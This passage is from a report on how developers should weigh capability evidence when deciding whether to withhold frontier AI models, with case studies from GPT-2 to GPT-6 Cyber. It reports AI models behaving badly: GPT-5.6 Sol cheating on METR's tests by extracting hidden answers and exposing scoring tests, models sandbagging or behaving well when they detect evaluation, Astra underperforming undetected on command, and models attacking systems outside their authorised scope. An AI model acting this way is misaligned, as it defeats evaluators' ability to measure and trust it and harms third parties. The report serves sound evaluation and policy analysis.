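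Evidence can also change the threshold. If rivals' releases make restriction less effective, so that *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold rises to 25%, and a developer who was right to restrict at 11% should now release even at 20%. If *e* fell below 0.05, the threshold would be over 100%, and no test of the model's abilities could justify restriction. A result showing that a model is useful to defenders also raises the threshold, because it increases *B*.

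Nobody can measure the likelihood ratio of a test for a danger that has never occurred. But the developer in the first example only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below 2.7, and a rough estimate may be enough for that. If reasonable estimates fall on both sides of 2.7, the developer has a good reason to pay for a better test.

### What different kinds of evidence can distinguish

General benchmarks are usually the weakest evidence about a particular danger. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A high score shows that a model learns quickly, but many models that learn quickly would never help anyone attack a hospital. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model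 predicts text, is even less informative about any particular harm. General scores still have some value because abilities tend to improve together, so a large jump is a good reason to run more specific tests.

Domain tests measure knowledge of the dangerous subject itself. For some years, a low score helped rule out danger, because a model that knew less than a biologist about growing viruses was unlikely to help much with making one. That argument mostly no longer holds. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's (2026) lessons from a biology trial. Once most new models beat the experts, a high score barely distinguishes models that could help an untrained person in a laboratory from those that could not. Tests that require a complete piece of work, such as AISI's simulated attacks on computer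 networks, can still distinguish between models.

An uplift study compares people working with and without an AI system on a task of concern. It therefore measures what a release would change, which a test of the model alone cannot do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Solving such problems is still far from growing a virus, so the result is stronger evidence about knowledge than about practical skill.

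Incidents can have the highest likelihood ratios, since a successful attack shows that somebody could carry it out with the tools they had. But incidents arrive later than other evidence, and their absence is hard to interpret, because attackers hide and victims may not know how they were attacked. An incident is also weak evidence of how often similar attacks will succeed. If the attackers used a model that anyone can download, the incident also bears on *e*, because restricting a similar model would not take the capability away from them.

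### The biology trial

The largest uplift study in a physical laboratory shows how much work such evidence takes to produce and how hard it can be to use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, run in the summer of 2025, that randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using language models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant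 was in.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the group with access to them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The group with access also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a small reduction, no effect or a more than twofold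 improvement.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for the null result. If the models doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would find no significant effect 64% of the time. If they had no effect, it would find no significant effect about 95% of the time, assuming the usual 5% false-positive rate. The ratio for a doubling is 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67, so someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely would now put the doubling at 40%. For a tripling the ratio is about 0.28, and someone who had been evenly split between a tripling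 and no effect would now put the tripling at 22%. The actual counts are slightly stronger evidence against an effect than these ratios suggest, because the group with language models did a little worse than the other. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one.

Parry, Williams and colleagues also measured how much the result changed forecasts of biological risk. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 27% of the people with language models would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Yet when respondents learned the result, their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell only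 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 30 did not change their forecast.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a 2026 repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without. The median estimate was 0.7%. These forecasts cover every human-caused outbreak, including laboratory accidents, so a developer could not use them directly as *p*. But they suggest that even a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker faces many obstacles that the trial did not test. Such a result would change the decision of a developer already near the threshold, but many other developers would decide as before.

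### What the trial can support a year later

The trial's result that will stay useful longest is its estimate that about 7% of novices can do this work with only the internet. Experts had disagreed about that figure, and future trials can use it as a baseline for new models. The trial also showed that models which beat experts on written questions may help novices much less in the lab than their scores suggest. The same caution should apply to high scores on written tests today, although the gap may have narrowed.

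The trial cannot show that late-2026 models give novices little help. The 2025 models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that make fewer such errors. People are also getting better at using language models. Two in five participants who had them never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

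The trial also did not test whether a model could help a trained biologist, who would know which answers to distrust. In other respects, the participants' work was easier than a real attacker's would be, because they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. METR says nobody yet knows whether trials of this kind overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory.

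A trial takes much longer than most release schedules allow. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the faster tests that developers run on each model in between. But this works only if a developer can reverse a release or at least tighten the safeguards afterwards. A company that offers a model as a service can still do so if a trial produces a worrying result six months later. Once a company has published the weights, it no longer has that option, so it needs the stronger evidence before release.

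### Faults that make a model look weaker

Most of the common faults in capability tests make models look weaker than they are. These faults are usually failures of elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to draw out a model's full ability.

Poor elicitation mainly weakens reassuring results. In the earlier invented test, 60% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones would pass. A fail has a ratio of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, which would lower *p* from 15% to about 8% and permit release at the 10% threshold. If the testers use a clumsy set-up, so that only 30% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones pass, a pass still has a ratio of 3, but the ratio of a fail is now 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. A fail then lowers *p* only to about 12%, which is still above the threshold, so the developer should keep the restriction.

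ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the set-up can change a score. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it considered capable of difficult mathematics, had scored only 7.8% on these games. It found that the official harness, the software that connects the model to the game, threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the same model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

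OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing memory. Astra still scored 96.7% with those features and no extra reasoning. The harness with OpenAI's features was also cheaper.

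ARC Prize publishes both figures because they have different uses. The figure from the standard harness is better for comparing models, because the harness tests every company's model in the same way. The other figure measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Someone deciding whether to release Astra should give that figure more weight, because OpenAI uses these features in its own products and recommends them to customers.

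People can also exaggerate progress by comparing scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol had used the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but a puzzle score has little bearing on whether Astra could help someone commit a serious crime, so neither of Astra's scores should change a release decision much without more specific tests.

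Researchers may also test the wrong model for the question readers want answered. In *Frontier Lag* (May 2026, revised September), Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They compared the best model tested in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's index of general ability, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

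The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing was done 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers for which they had both a stated date and an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that give a date may be unusually careful in other ways, so this lower figure may not apply to the whole literature. It is still reason enough not to rely on the higher one.

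A paper can reasonably study an old model if its conclusions are about that model, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the papers with full text that tested models capable of extended reasoning, only 21.2% reported whether the researchers had switched it on. A government that relied on these abstracts to judge what current systems can do would probably underestimate them.

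Nobody repeated the papers' tests with newer models, so the audit does not show that the papers' conclusions are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor also found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions about AI had used older models than papers with positive ones. A developer who finds an old negative result should therefore treat it as weak evidence about a new model, and rerun the test if the answer could change the decision.

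### Abilities that appear after release

Even a careful test with the newest model can become outdated without any change to the model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to improve a finished model: giving it more computing time per problem, building a system of tools and instructions around it (often called scaffolding), or combining it with something the developer lacked, such as classified data. Most systems built on models do not go beyond what was already possible, but a few do. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw.

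Attackers can build such systems too. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex one around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Goemans and colleagues argue that building these systems costs little compared with training a model, and that the method can spread freely once someone has found it. A test before release therefore underestimates what people will eventually do with the model. The size of the gap depends on who those people are, so Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get out of the model within a given time.

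Techniques that improve a model by using more computing time can make it more dangerous and also make withholding it less effective. One new technique of this kind allowed a small open-weight model from the Qwen family to perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. If attackers can make up for a weaker model in this way, they have less need for the restricted one. A developer who learns of such a technique should therefore reassess both the danger of its own model and the benefit of withholding it.

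Testing before release is still useful, because a better underlying model usually makes the surrounding tools more effective. Goemans and colleagues accept that controls on models will remain useful, but argue for adding controls on the systems that people build with models, the companies that provide them, the AI agents that act for users and the cloud services that run them. Developers could also adapt their existing controls, for example by monitoring models after release or working with outside testers to draw out more of a model's ability.

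### When the model breaks the rules of the test

Scoring choices can make a model look weaker or stronger. METR measures a model's ability at software work by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to score its work.

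METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, but removed so many of the longest tasks that the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both.

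Counting cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success overstates its ability to write software, since copying a hidden answer doesn't show that the model could work it out. But for someone worried about cyber attacks, breaking into the test is itself relevant evidence, which is lost if the score records it only as a failure.

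METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This is one of the capability thresholds at which OpenAI has said in advance that it will add safeguards. METR based its conclusions on Sol's scores on other benchmarks and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models. A disputed measurement need not delay a decision if other evidence puts the model clearly on one side of the threshold. Here, the other evidence was not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions.

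A model that recognises a test can also distort the result. It might perform badly on purpose, which would make it look less capable than it is, or behave well only because it suspects that someone is watching, which would make it look safer than it is. METR observed that Sol often showed awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, but this does not show that Sol performed badly on purpose.

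A good result should then barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of safe models would behave well in a test, and that 90% of unsafe ones would too, because they detect that they are being tested. Good behaviour would be only about 1.06 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one.

METR therefore took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect this misbehaviour, OpenAI would probably also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that finding out whether such a model behaved better or only hid its misbehaviour would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not get in an ordinary pre-release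 evaluation.

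## What happened when developers withheld their strongest models?

Since 2019, several developers have announced that they would not release their strongest model to everyone at once. In 2019 the worry was fake text, while the 2026 restrictions are mostly about attacks on software. The table compares five cases.

| Model | Evidence the developer gave | Who else checked | Who got access first | How long it lasted | What ended it |
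|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Samples of its writing | Selected research partners | Partners working on countermeasures | 264 days | The last step of a staged release |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Flaws in real software, test scores | Software maintainers, AISI | 11 partners and over 40 other organisations | About two months | Wider release of a similar model, Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Internal cyber tests, expert assessments | Outside testers of its safeguards | The public, but without all of its cyber functions | Ongoing for those functions | Nothing yet |
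| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | Benchmarks, a flaw in hospital software | Outside testers of its safeguards | Vetted cyber defenders | 13 days for the guarded version | Release to paying customers |
| GPT-6 Cyber (November 2026) | Flaws in Firefox and Linux, test scores | Mozilla, for the Firefox flaws | Selected security customers | Ongoing | Nothing yet |

### GPT-2 and the staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the model out of concern that fluent machine-written text would make spam or disinformation worse. It supported this warning mainly with examples of what the model could write. Crootof recounts that GPT-2, given two sentences about unicorns in the Andes, produced a coherent nine-paragraph news article. Such samples showed that the model was fluent, but they could not show whether its fluency would have the effects OpenAI feared.

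OpenAI published a small version with about 124 million parameters and kept back the full model, which had about 1.5 billion. It first called this withholding and, according to MIT Technology Review, didn't describe the plan as a "staged release" of increasingly large versions until May. That month it published a version with 345 million parameters and offered the two largest to partners working on countermeasures. In August it published a version with 774 million, along with a paper on what had happened so far.

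OpenAI also said in August that a finding by one of its partners, or malicious use of the version it had just published, might change its plan to release the full model within a few months. Stating these conditions made the restriction easier to judge. Neither event seems to have happened. OpenAI released the full weights in November and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", according to The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019).

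By then the restriction was probably delaying very few people. VentureBeat reported in August that OpenAI had spoken with five organisations that had already replicated the model. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, rebuilt the largest version and planned to publish it, but decided not to in order to support a norm of responsible release. So the restriction lasted partly because people who could have published a copy chose not to. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger language models since August, but it kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

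Other developers followed the example. Grover's developers withheld the large version of their fake-news model, partly because of OpenAI's argument. AI21 Labs published a model with 345 million parameters, arguing that similar models of that size were already public. This was an early use of the marginal risk argument, although size is a poor measure of what a model can do.

Researchers disagreed at the time about whether OpenAI had been prudent or had staged a publicity stunt. Some accused it of fear-mongering, and others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". People can now download far stronger models, and they remember GPT-2 more as a trial of a procedure than as a danger averted. Commey calls the episode the canonical example of using time as a policy tool. Shortly before the full release, Crootof had similarly argued that the episode had started a much-needed discussion, whether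 or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold.

That seems a fair judgement. OpenAI did not know how people would use the model, and it chose an option it could reverse. But the specific fear was poorly supported, and the last few months of the restriction achieved little beyond completing the experiment.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave much stronger evidence when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It had concluded that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have models with the same ability. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available and would instead give it to selected defenders.

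According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three examples:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it;
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without noticing the problem;
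- several flaws in the Linux kernel, which the model combined to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Maintainers had repaired all of these by the time of the announcement. They had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, so their repairs are better evidence than the company's word. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Once a fix is out and Anthropic reveals the description, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. Until then, outsiders can't check how serious the flaw is or whether it exists.

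Mythos Preview also scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of finding and reproducing software flaws, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, according to DataNorth AI's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. Earlier Claude models had consistently failed to turn the flaws they found into working attacks, but Mythos Preview did so for 72.4% of the flaws it identified.

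Because the three showcased examples are now public, other researchers can test whether smaller or open models would find them too. The result depends heavily on how the test is set up, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview did nearly all of its work without human steering. A small model that succeeded only at the easier task could still be useful to an attacker, who could write a program that feeds it one piece of code after another. But the attacker would then have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms, so a test should also count false alarms.

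AISI independently tested a different ability by running Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and later in 6 of 10. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. OpenAI's own figures for this network are 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 7 of 10 for the later GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models precisely. Even if Mythos Preview's true success rate were 45% both times, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the results suggest that a rival came close to Mythos Preview within weeks. This reduced the benefit of withholding the model, though perhaps not by much, because an attacker who uses a rival's hosted service still has to get past its safeguards.

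### Who received Mythos Preview, and what they fixed

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic in Project Glasswing at launch, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in model usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security.

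The benefit of a defender-first window depends on how many flaws defenders fix in time, as Commey's formula shows, and the number they find is a poor guide to this. In its announcement, Anthropic reported "thousands" of flaws found but gave only a few examples of flaws fixed. The company promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the fixes it could disclose. It also planned to work on ways to sort reports and produce patches automatically, because a model that finds thousands of flaws can easily overwhelm the people who fix them.

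Anthropic ended the restriction for most users by releasing a new model. It had said from the start that it hoped to offer Mythos-class models to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less risky model. In June 2026, it published the system card for Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, which it released more widely.

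Anthropic still limits some abilities, and access with fewer safeguards, to people it has vetted. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three access tiers, which include Mythos 5.1. This application process replaced a list of chosen organisations, and members of Project Glasswing are moving to the tier called Specialized Access.

### Different versions for different users

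On 7 August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based the warning on internal tests and expert assessments. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

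Less than four weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and released it to the public. Under OpenAI's framework, the threshold calls for stronger safeguards but does not forbid release. Google has described a similar rule. Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told Axios in July that the company would not launch a model at a critical level without appropriate protections (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026).

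The case for releasing Astra therefore depended on its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was much harder to trick into harmful answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI had trained it to refuse more requests from users the company had flagged as high risk. The overview also reports that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform in tests without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. This makes the reassuring results on safeguards and behaviour that supported the release less reliable, but gives no reason to doubt Astra's high cyber score.

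Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that OpenAI made some of Astra's cyber abilities harder to access than others, although the broadly released version can do defensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers that the company had already set up for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and other advanced research.

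These tiers differ greatly in practice. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports OpenAI's tests of the models available in August. The public GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced cyber work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The version in Daybreak Blue responded to 2%, and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95%. Daybreak Blue customers may still get useful help with other defensive tasks, but for advanced work they had almost nothing that the public lacked. The number of members in a defender programme can therefore greatly overstate how many defenders have the restricted ability.

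GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, followed on 5 November. OpenAI rated it Critical, gave it first to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to admit all approved ones over the following weeks. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can attack a specified flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, Astra 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. GPT-6 Cyber scored only about six points higher than Astra, so much of the difference between them is that GPT-6 Cyber refuses fewer such requests.

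OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified the 81 flaws as high severity. One of its senior engineers told Help Net Security that the model had found flaws that several earlier frontier models had missed (*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). However, the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* described independent verification as limited.

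Reports also disagree about how many of the flaws have been fixed. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that Mozilla had begun to release fixes and that OpenAI had sent 304 critical findings to the Linux maintainers with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays reporting by the trade publication CyberScoop, says the owners had already patched everything. CNA's more cautious account is more plausible, since Help Net Security also mentions fixes for only "many" of the Firefox flaws. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them.

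The Linux work cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch figures that The Vanguard USA repeats, or roughly $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. That made the flaws cheap to find, and an attacker with the same model would need only one exploitable flaw.

### Thirteen days for Gemini 4 Argon

Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon for the shortest time. On 30 September 2026, it gave the model only to trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, and on 13 October it released the model to developers and businesses worldwide. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of the defenders the company wants to reach early.

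Google said that Argon could find, confirm and patch critical flaws without human help. Its example was a flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide that exposed sensitive personal information and that earlier frontier models had missed. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) points out that Google did not name the software or say whether the flaw had been fixed. The results on finding flaws came from internal tests.

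Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench, a test of repairing security flaws, the same as Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. OpenAI had already released Astra by then. The result doesn't support the idea that Argon was far more capable than its rivals, but it also can't show that Argon was no more dangerous than Astra, because the test measures repair and not attack.

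Thirteen days also gives defenders very little time to find flaws, write patches and get people to install them. At Commey's baseline speeds for defenders and adversaries, a window this short would succeed only about 8% of the time. That calculation assumes that the public release gives attackers the full ability, but Google says it released the public version with safeguards. The version without cyber guardrails remained limited to vetted defenders, and CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that Google planned to admit hundreds more organisations to the programme.

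The delay probably helped Google's own preparations more. Google said it was still adjusting the guardrails based on feedback from early testers and taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release access process. It published a 217-page safety report with the model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the report's length but complained that he often could not tell what the scores meant. He also noted that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several of the company's risk thresholds.

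### A model withheld because of its own behaviour

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October 2026 but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). In early November, OpenAI listed two other 6.1 models, Sol and Terra, among its publications, but not Astra.

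Vetting customers does little to stop a model from going beyond its task. The access rules for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber are based on the assumption that malicious users are the main danger, so the developer looks for users with good intentions. But if a hospital's security team asks a model to test one server and the model also breaks into a supplier's network, the team's good intentions have not prevented the break-in. Giving such a model to defenders first would put them at risk before anyone else. The developer has to change the model or confine it so tightly that it cannot reach anything outside its task.

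OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber for this kind of behaviour before releasing it. To imitate the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI placed a vulnerable service outside the permitted area and counted how often the model attacked it. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked the service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

This is a large improvement if the test resembles real work. According to The Insider, OpenAI was still concerned that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour, and a test that imitates a famous incident may be fairly easy to recognise. The comparison also shows that a model's cyber rating is not enough to decide whether to release it. OpenAI gave customers GPT-6 Cyber, which is highly capable, because it usually stayed within its limits. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its limits, and vetting could not have made up for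 that.

### Publicity and favouritism

Since GPT-2, people have accused developers of exaggerating danger for publicity, since a warning that a model is too powerful to sell also advertises it. Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos Preview, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes as the company's first for a model it was not offering commercially.

A developer that warns of a danger for publicity may still be right about it. Crootof proposes that developers disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can criticise weak reasons. By that standard, the accusation of publicity-seeking fits GPT-2 better than Mythos Preview. OpenAI had shown that GPT-2 wrote well and asked people to imagine the harm. Anthropic could point to flaws that maintainers had repaired, and AISI had also tested the model. The accusation is stronger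 when nobody outside the company can check the claim, as with Google's unnamed hospital software.

It fits the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra least well, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch of its flagship and drew attention to a fault in its own work. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, since few businesses would want to pay for one that might break into someone else's systems.

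The complaint that restriction favours large firms is harder to answer. Project Glasswing's launch partners include several of the world's richest companies, some of which compete with firms that were left out. Price is another barrier, because once participants used up their free credits, Anthropic planned to charge them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, more than six times the regular prices Google later announced for Argon.

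Anthropic defends its choice by arguing that the partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target. When Apple or Microsoft repairs an operating system, people and small businesses that have never heard of Project Glasswing receive the fix. This is a good argument for widely shared software, but such fixes do not help a town council with its own old billing program, which no large partner has any reason to examine. Commey similarly argues that additional maintainers know programs, languages and countries that a few large teams repeating the same procedure would not cover.

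OpenAI has tried to meet the objection by committing $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. It also lists "democratizing cyber defense" first among the aims of its cybersecurity plan. But some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, The Vanguard USA reports, citing TechCrunch. The subsidy doesn't change which requests the models accept, so a community bank that joins Daybreak Blue will still face this problem if that version refuses almost all advanced requests.

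### When no disaster follows

The absence of disaster in the months after OpenAI restricted GPT-2 does little to show whether the restriction was justified. Critics can argue that the warning was false, and defenders can argue that OpenAI's caution prevented harm, but both explanations predict the same outcome.

A year without a disaster is only weak evidence that a restricted model was harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model has a 30% chance of causing a disaster within a year of open release, that restriction prevents 80% of such disasters, and that a harmless model never causes one. A dangerous model under restriction would then have a 94% chance of going a year without causing a disaster. After such a year, someone who had thought the model equally likely to be dangerous or harmless should lower the probability of danger only from 50% to about 48%. If the developer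 had released the model openly, a year without a disaster should lower it to about 41%, which is a larger change but still weak evidence about a rare disaster.

For this reason, the period after November 2019 is a better test of the fears about GPT-2 than the 264 days before it. When OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, the largest version people had been able to download had about half the parameters of the full model. The report also covered only misuse that somebody had noticed, and fluent fake text is hard to notice.

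The reasons for ending the restrictions don't show whether they were needed either. OpenAI completed the staged release of GPT-2 partly to finish an experiment, while Anthropic and Google waited for better safeguards. None of them ended a restriction because someone had shown that the model was harmless without safeguards.

Defenders' records of when they put protections in place would be more useful evidence. For each flaw that Mythos Preview found in Project Glasswing, researchers could compare the date when most users had installed the fix with the date when an open-weight model could first find the same flaw. If the fix came first for most of the serious flaws, the restriction gave defenders useful time. If the open-weight model usually came first, defenders outside the programme might have been safer with earlier access to Mythos Preview.

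## How can new evidence be told apart from changed incentives?

When a company restricts a model and warns that it is dangerous, critics often reply that the company wants publicity or is protecting its revenue. It is hard to tell who is right, because an advance in capability strengthens both the safety and the commercial reasons for restricting a model, and either might be enough on its own. For example, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws can do more harm if misused, but customers will also pay more for it, and its developer has more to lose if rivals learn how to build one.

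### When secrecy pays and when openness pays

Commey expresses what a private laboratory wants as

*U* = *π* − *χ* × *J*.

Here *π* is the profit the laboratory expects from a release policy, *J* is the total harm that would follow, and *χ* is the share of that harm the laboratory would bear itself, for example through lawsuits. The laboratory chooses the policy with the highest *U*.

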